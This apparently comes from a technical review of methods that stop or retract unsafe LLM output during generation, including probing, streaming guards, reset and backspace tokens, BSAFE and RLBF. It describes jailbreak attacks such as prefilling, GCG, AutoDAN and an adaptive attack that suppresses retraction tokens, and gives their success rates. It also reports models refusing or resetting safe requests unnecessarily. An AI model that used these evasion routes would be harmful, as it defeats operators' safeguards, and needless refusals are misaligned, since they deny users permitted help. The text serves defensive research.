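Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that models sometimes add a warning after giving a harmful answer, and used this to detect harmful responses. At randomly chosen steps, the software temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the response and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If this is likely enough, the software ends the response and returns a fixed refusal instead of rolling back. A copy of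 the model with a little extra training runs the test, while the original writes the response.

In one example, a user asked for a guide to identity theft. After the introduction, the tokens in "illegal and unethical" had an average probability of about 1%. This rose to 85% after a passage on collecting personal details, then fell to 0.5% after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes. A test on the finished response alone would have missed the harm.

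Zhao and colleagues checked 20% of steps and tested seven kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The share of prompts that led to a safe output rose from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral-7B. Against one attack on Qwen, checking only the finished response led to safe outputs for 28.8% of prompts, compared with 96.0% for checking during generation.

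These results vary by model and attack. On a smaller set of prompts, an attack called DRA still got harmful answers from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GLM-4 on 25% to 39% of requests.

The method increased response time by 48%, or by 12% when it checked only 5% of steps. It also wrongly refused 18 questions with Qwen and 11 with Mistral on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game.

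A streaming system that stops dangerous answers still needs a buffer. If the software checks 5% of steps, the checks are 20 tokens apart on average, and the user could read the start of a dangerous answer between them.

The choice between stopping and rolling back depends partly on who is asking. If a guard mistakenly stops an answer to a novelist planning a murder scene, the novelist loses the whole answer, while rollback might cause only a short delay and an unnecessary apology. The operator can therefore use a more sensitive guard with rollback. Rollback has less advantage when the user is attempting a jailbreak, because the answer is less likely to contain anything worth saving.

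### Running a guard during generation

CARE's guard has almost twice as many parameters as the model it monitors, so Hu and colleagues don't run it after every token. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* is designed to check more often. It scores one token while the main model generates the next, so it delays generation only if it is slower than the main model.

A guard can also reuse the main model's calculations. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The classifier slows generation by less than 0.5%, and Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models. Developers can also train a model to trigger its own rollback.

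The report names two industry systems that use internal states this way, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Alibaba's Kelp. *Kelp* (2025) points out that developers had trained and tested earlier streaming guards on public datasets instead of on output from the models they were meant to monitor. An operator should therefore test a guard on its own model's partial responses before choosing a buffer length.

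*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it, which avoids the delay of waiting for the end of a sentence or chunk. But it keeps no buffer of approved tokens, so if the guard recognizes the harm only at the tenth token of a passage, the first nine are already on the screen.

### How retries exploit a guard's mistakes

Repeated checks give a guard more chances to reject a harmless response. A 400-token response with a check every 20 tokens goes through 20 checks. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the guard would flag 9.5% of harmless responses at least once. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guards block sensitive but harmless text and miss jailbreaks because they can't read what comes next.

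Retries also give harmful text more chances to pass, because the loop ends as soon as the guard accepts a draft. Suppose a jailbreak makes every draft harmful and the guard misses 10% of them at random. If the software refuses after the first detection, a harmful response reaches the user 10% of the time. If it allows five retries before refusing, that rises to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). Retrying with the same instruction can therefore be more dangerous than stopping when a prompt reliably causes harm. However, a real guard's mistakes are unlikely to be this random, and a changed instruction may produce a safe draft.

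CARE's test can't detect this problem, because Hu and colleagues used the same classifier as the guard and as the judge of the final responses. In the example, the judge would reject 90% of responses without retries and 53% with them, which looks like an improvement even though every response is harmful. The real harmful rate in the BeaverTails test could therefore be higher than 4.53%. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by judging responses with a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, and Fonseca and colleagues also used a judge other than their detector.

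The comparison between CARE's methods is also less reliable than it looks from the figures, because some methods may produce more harmful text that this classifier misses. The tests used only one small model, so the results may not hold for more capable ones. A more capable model might criticize itself more effectively, but it might also write harmful text that is harder for a guard to recognize.

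Kang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on their method's risk, which holds with a chosen level of confidence. They define risk by the guard's score, so the limit doesn't cover harm that the guard misses. The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample used to set the limit, but attackers can choose prompts that don't.

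## Models trained to retract their own unsafe text

Developers can train the language model to detect its own unsafe text instead of running a separate guard. They add a special token to the model's vocabulary, and when the model emits it, the serving software removes earlier text from what the user receives. This check needs no extra computation because the model already computes a probability for every token at each step.

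### Backspace tokens

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a model to use a backspace token, which deletes the token before it. They were trying to stop errors from accumulating, not to prevent harm. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without one. After a mistake, the text looks less like the model's training data, so further mistakes become more likely.

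To teach the model when to use the backspace token, Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a random wrong token into the training text, followed by a backspace and the correct continuation. When the model emits a backspace, the software also removes the deleted token from the KV cache. In four arithmetic examples printed in the paper, the researchers placed wrong digits at the start of the answer. The model deleted them every time, though it didn't always reach the right result.

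On ordinary text, the full method scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, compared with 0.85 for standard training. Adding backspace examples to standard training gave 0.84, so the backspace token did not help without the new training objective.

A backspace is better suited to correcting a wrong digit than to removing a harmful paragraph. Deleting 40 tokens takes 40 backspaces in a row, and a model that emits each one with 99% probability completes the series only 67% of the time. At temperature zero, the model can also get stuck regenerating the text it deleted, as with a plain retry, because backspacing restores the earlier context exactly.

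### Starting again with a reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024; published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), replaced the backspace with a reset token that discards the whole response so far. They suggest that recognizing unsafe text after writing some of it may be easier for a model than avoiding it for every possible prompt. In one example, a user asked for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence. The model wrote "Sure," then a reset token, then a reply asking the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

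The software deletes the reset token and everything before it from the user's copy, but the discarded text stays in the model's context. The rollback in earlier cases instead returned the model itself to an earlier point. The model can use the failed attempt as a guide to what to avoid. Because its context has changed, it also doesn't get stuck the way a model with a backspace does.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for a single reset per response. With one reset, the failed attempt, the reset token and the new response form an ordinary sequence of tokens that existing training methods can handle. With unlimited deletions, the same partial text could occur several times during one response, and training would have to treat writing as a series of editing decisions, a setting where standard methods for training chatbots don't obviously work. If the model emits several resets anyway,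 the software keeps only the text after the last one.

### The two training stages

The training data consisted of 12,260 pairs of responses to general requests and 1,367 pairs for safety. In each safety pair, one response was safe and the other unsafe according to Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier. Zhang and colleagues tried an equal mix of general and safety data, but it made the model much less helpful without making it meaningfully safer.

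The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples. The software cuts the unsafe response at random points until Llama Guard 2 classifies the remaining opening as unsafe. The model then learns to follow that opening with a reset token and the safe response. It isn't trained to write the opening itself, since that would make unsafe openings more likely.

The second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer one response over another:

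- **When to reset:** the model learns to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe response over the complete unsafe response.
- **When not to reset:** the model learns to prefer a complete safe response over a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe response.

Neither comparison penalizes the model for discarding a safe opening and writing another safe response, which may help explain the unnecessary resets in the results.

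### Safety and helpfulness

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, on the same data with and without resets. The table shows each model's share of unsafe responses to 1,033 harmful prompts at temperature zero, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness.

| Training | Gemma, unsafe | Gemma, helpfulness | Llama, unsafe | Llama, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
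| First stage, no reset | 10.6% | 5.05 | 5.3% | 6.67 |
| First stage, reset | 9.0% | 4.88 | 4.8% | 6.82 |
| Both stages, no reset | 10.8% | 5.20 | 5.2% | 6.68 |
| Both stages, reset | 6.1% | 4.96 | 1.5% | 7.12 |

The first stage made little difference because the models rarely used the token. Gemma reset 2.4% of its responses and Llama 0.2%. After the second stage, these rates rose to 60.6% and 49.9%. Llama became safer without becoming less helpful, while Gemma's helpfulness score fell slightly. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and judged the responses, which raises the same doubt as in the CARE test.

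Resets helped more when the models sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama's unsafe rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. A user who keeps regenerating the response can still get an unsafe one. With ten samples per prompt, Llama produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of prompts without resets and 16% with them.

### When the model doesn't signal

Nothing forces the model to emit the reset token, and a jailbreak can make it less likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks:

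- **Prefilling** supplies the start of the response, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that."
- **GCG** searches for a string of apparent gibberish that makes a harmful answer more likely.
- **AutoDAN** rewrites hand-made jailbreaks into long, readable prompts.
- **The adaptive attack** extends GCG by also searching for a string that makes the reset token unlikely at every position.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

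| Attack | Gemma, no reset | Gemma, reset | Llama, no reset | Llama, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

Under the AutoDAN attack, Gemma reset only 23.5% of its responses. Llama reset 84.5%, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time. Since only 15.5% of Llama's responses had no reset, at least 21.5% must have been harmful even after a reset, whereas a single reset was usually enough for ordinary harmful prompts.

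An operator could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. This would limit AutoDAN's success against Llama to 15.5%, but it would also turn every unnecessary reset into a refusal.

### BSAFE: replacing only the faulty passage

A full reset is wasteful when a long answer contains one small fault. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. If the comment takes up tokens 1,901 to 1,910, a reset discards 1,900 good tokens to remove ten bad ones, and the new version may contain a different fault.

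A model trained with BSAFE replaces only the bad passage:

1. It emits a token that marks the start of a correction.
2. It repeats the faulty passage, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It emits a second token and writes a replacement.
4. It continues with the rest of the answer.

The correction tokens can be specific to a policy, such as one on toxicity or bias, so an operator can use a logit bias to make one kind of correction less likely. This might be done, for instance, when medical researchers need information that the model would otherwise withhold.

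Sel and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B to generate 128,000 training questions and answers with harmful passages partway through, along with replacements for those passages. They tested a smaller Gemma model on 100 prefilled responses that started helpfully and turned toxic. The attack succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary model, 45% against a model trained to reset and 9% against BSAFE. The test favoured BSAFE because the prefilled responses closely resembled the training data.

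BSAFE left scores on two mathematics tests almost unchanged, but its training data included problems from the same collections as the tests. A later comparison on general chat requests found that the synthetic data had made the answers worse. A judge model preferred the ordinary model's answers 71.8% of the time and the BSAFE-trained model's 28.2%.

### Telling the software how many tokens to remove

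That comparison comes from Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. With their method, RLBF, the model retracts a bad passage without repeating it. It emits one token for the category of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, then continues writing.

For example, one of the paper's prompts treats "A good leader is a man who works really hard" as a violation. If the model has just written "man", it could emit a category token and a command to remove one token, then continue with "person who works really hard". As with the reset token, the software edits only the user's copy, so "man" and the commands stay in the model's context.

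AprAD calculated its rollback distance from the model's probabilities, whereas a model trained with RLBF learns the distance from examples. To make these examples, Sel and colleagues took good answers from the model they were training and had a language model insert a harmful passage at a random but plausible place. They therefore knew exactly how many tokens to remove, and could use the original text as the correct continuation. Training on this data barely affected the quality of general answers, as the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time.

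The supervised stage used 300,000 of these examples. It taught the model to correct passages that someone else had inserted, which may differ from the mistakes the model makes itself.

### Learning from its own mistakes

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for each one:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, with or without retractions.
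2. A critic, which is another language model, identifies any violations.
3. The software gives each response a reward based on the critic's judgement.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, while a smaller term keeps the model close to the supervised examples.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without retracting anything | +1 |
| Left a violation in the response without retracting anything | −1 |
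| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Retracted safe text | −0.5 |

These rewards determine how certain the model should be before it retracts a passage. Let p be the probability that the passage is a violation, and suppose the model always continues well after retracting a real one. Retracting has an expected reward of p − 0.5(1 − p), and keeping the passage has one of (1 − p) − p. Retracting is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. A model that maximized its expected reward would therefore keep a passage with a 40% chance of being a violation. Changing the penalty for a missed violation from −1 to −5 would lower the threshold to 20%.

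A successful correction also earns the same reward as a response that was safe from the start, so training does little to discourage the model from writing harmful text that it can reliably retract.

An experiment with one of the models suggests that it relied on retraction. With retraction available, it gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. When Sel and colleagues blocked the retraction tokens, the rate rose to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained with similar rewards but without retraction. The rate was 7% when they blocked the tokens only in the middle of a response.

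### How RLBF compares with other methods

The main tests covered five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In the second test, an attacker inserted harmful text partway through the response. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models.

| Training method | Harmful LMSYS requests | Harmful text inserted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
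| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% |
| RLBF's supervised stage only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Full RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts the model's internal representations when it is about to produce harmful text, which often makes the output incoherent. The supervised stage was enough for inserted passages, which resembled its training examples. Reinforcement learning was needed for ordinary harmful requests, where the model had to detect violations in its own text.

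The shorter command also helped. With the same supervised data, BSAFE's repeat-and-replace format had a success rate of 17% to 22% on harmful requests. A full RLBF model used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, which Sel and colleagues estimate saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

GCG succeeded against RLBF 4.7% of the time on one set of prompts and 4.3% on another, and adapting the attack to suppress the retraction tokens didn't increase either figure. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original models'. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

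### Unnecessary retractions

The reset model retracted far more often than necessary. Llama reset half of its responses to harmful prompts, although a version with the same training but no resets gave unsafe responses only 5.2% of the time. In one example, the reset model refused to explain how to spread fake news, reset, and then refused again. These unnecessary resets waste time, but the user still gets a safe answer.

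On prompts unrelated to safety, the reset models almost never retracted anything. Mistaken retractions are more likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, but the experiments with resets and RLBF didn't measure those requests separately.

The check on RLBF's critic has a similar gap. The critic was at least 97.6% accurate on 100 hand-made examples, but Sel and colleagues list a severity for all 100, so every example apparently contained a violation. The test therefore measures how often the critic missed harm but not how often it flagged harmless text. If the critic raised many false alarms during training, the model would have learned to retract harmless passages too.

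*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover from unsafe reasoning without deleting it. During training, a guard finds the point where the model's written reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model practises continuing from there to a safe answer. It earns no reward for refusing a harmless request. The share of XSTest requests answered rose from 91.2% to 96.4% for one model and from 96.4% to 98.4% for another, but fell from 98.8% to 96.4% for a third. These figures don't measure how often the models changed course unnecessarily.

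### Retractions and streaming

A reset can come at any point, so a streaming system would have to hold back the whole response, as with AprAD. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token answer would take eight seconds to appear. Zhang and colleagues measured an average delay of only one extra second on harmful prompts, but they counted the time until the model generated the first token the user would keep, which can't be identified until the response is complete.

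An operator can make retractions less frequent by applying a logit bias to the reset token. A bias of −5 removed most of the measured slowdown with similar safety, while −20 doubled the unsafe rate. But even a rare reset could discard text from the beginning of the response, so the software would have to hold back just as much text.

RLBF needs to buffer only as many tokens as the model can delete at once. If that limit is 100 tokens, the delay is two seconds at 50 tokens per second.

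Self-ReSET needs no buffer if the operator hides the model's reasoning, because the model can correct itself before it starts the visible answer. It often fails to correct itself when the harm is hard to recognize. On an attack that inserts harmful intent into harmless-looking reasoning, the two models tested reached a safe answer only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

### Relying on the model's own judgement

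When a model checks its own output, the same network does the writing and the checking, so a jailbreak can affect both. An external guard can read the response without the prompt that manipulated the model. The operator can also update the guard without retraining the model, whereas the retraction tokens only let the operator change how often each type of correction occurs.

Some methods use the model itself to detect unsafe text without training it to emit a retraction token. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the software prompts the model to classify its partial response and compares the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless". If the model classifies the text as harmful, the software rolls back to the last point that the model classified as harmless. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a system that monitors the model's internal representations and repairs the response in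 place.

Further training can also weaken a model's ability to retract. In the BSAFE paper, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on 100 harmful examples. Prefilling attacks then succeeded 80.3% of the time if the defence preserved only the model's behaviour at the start of a response, but 7.7% of the time if it preserved the model's behaviour wherever a correction token had been likely. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could add this protection, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out.
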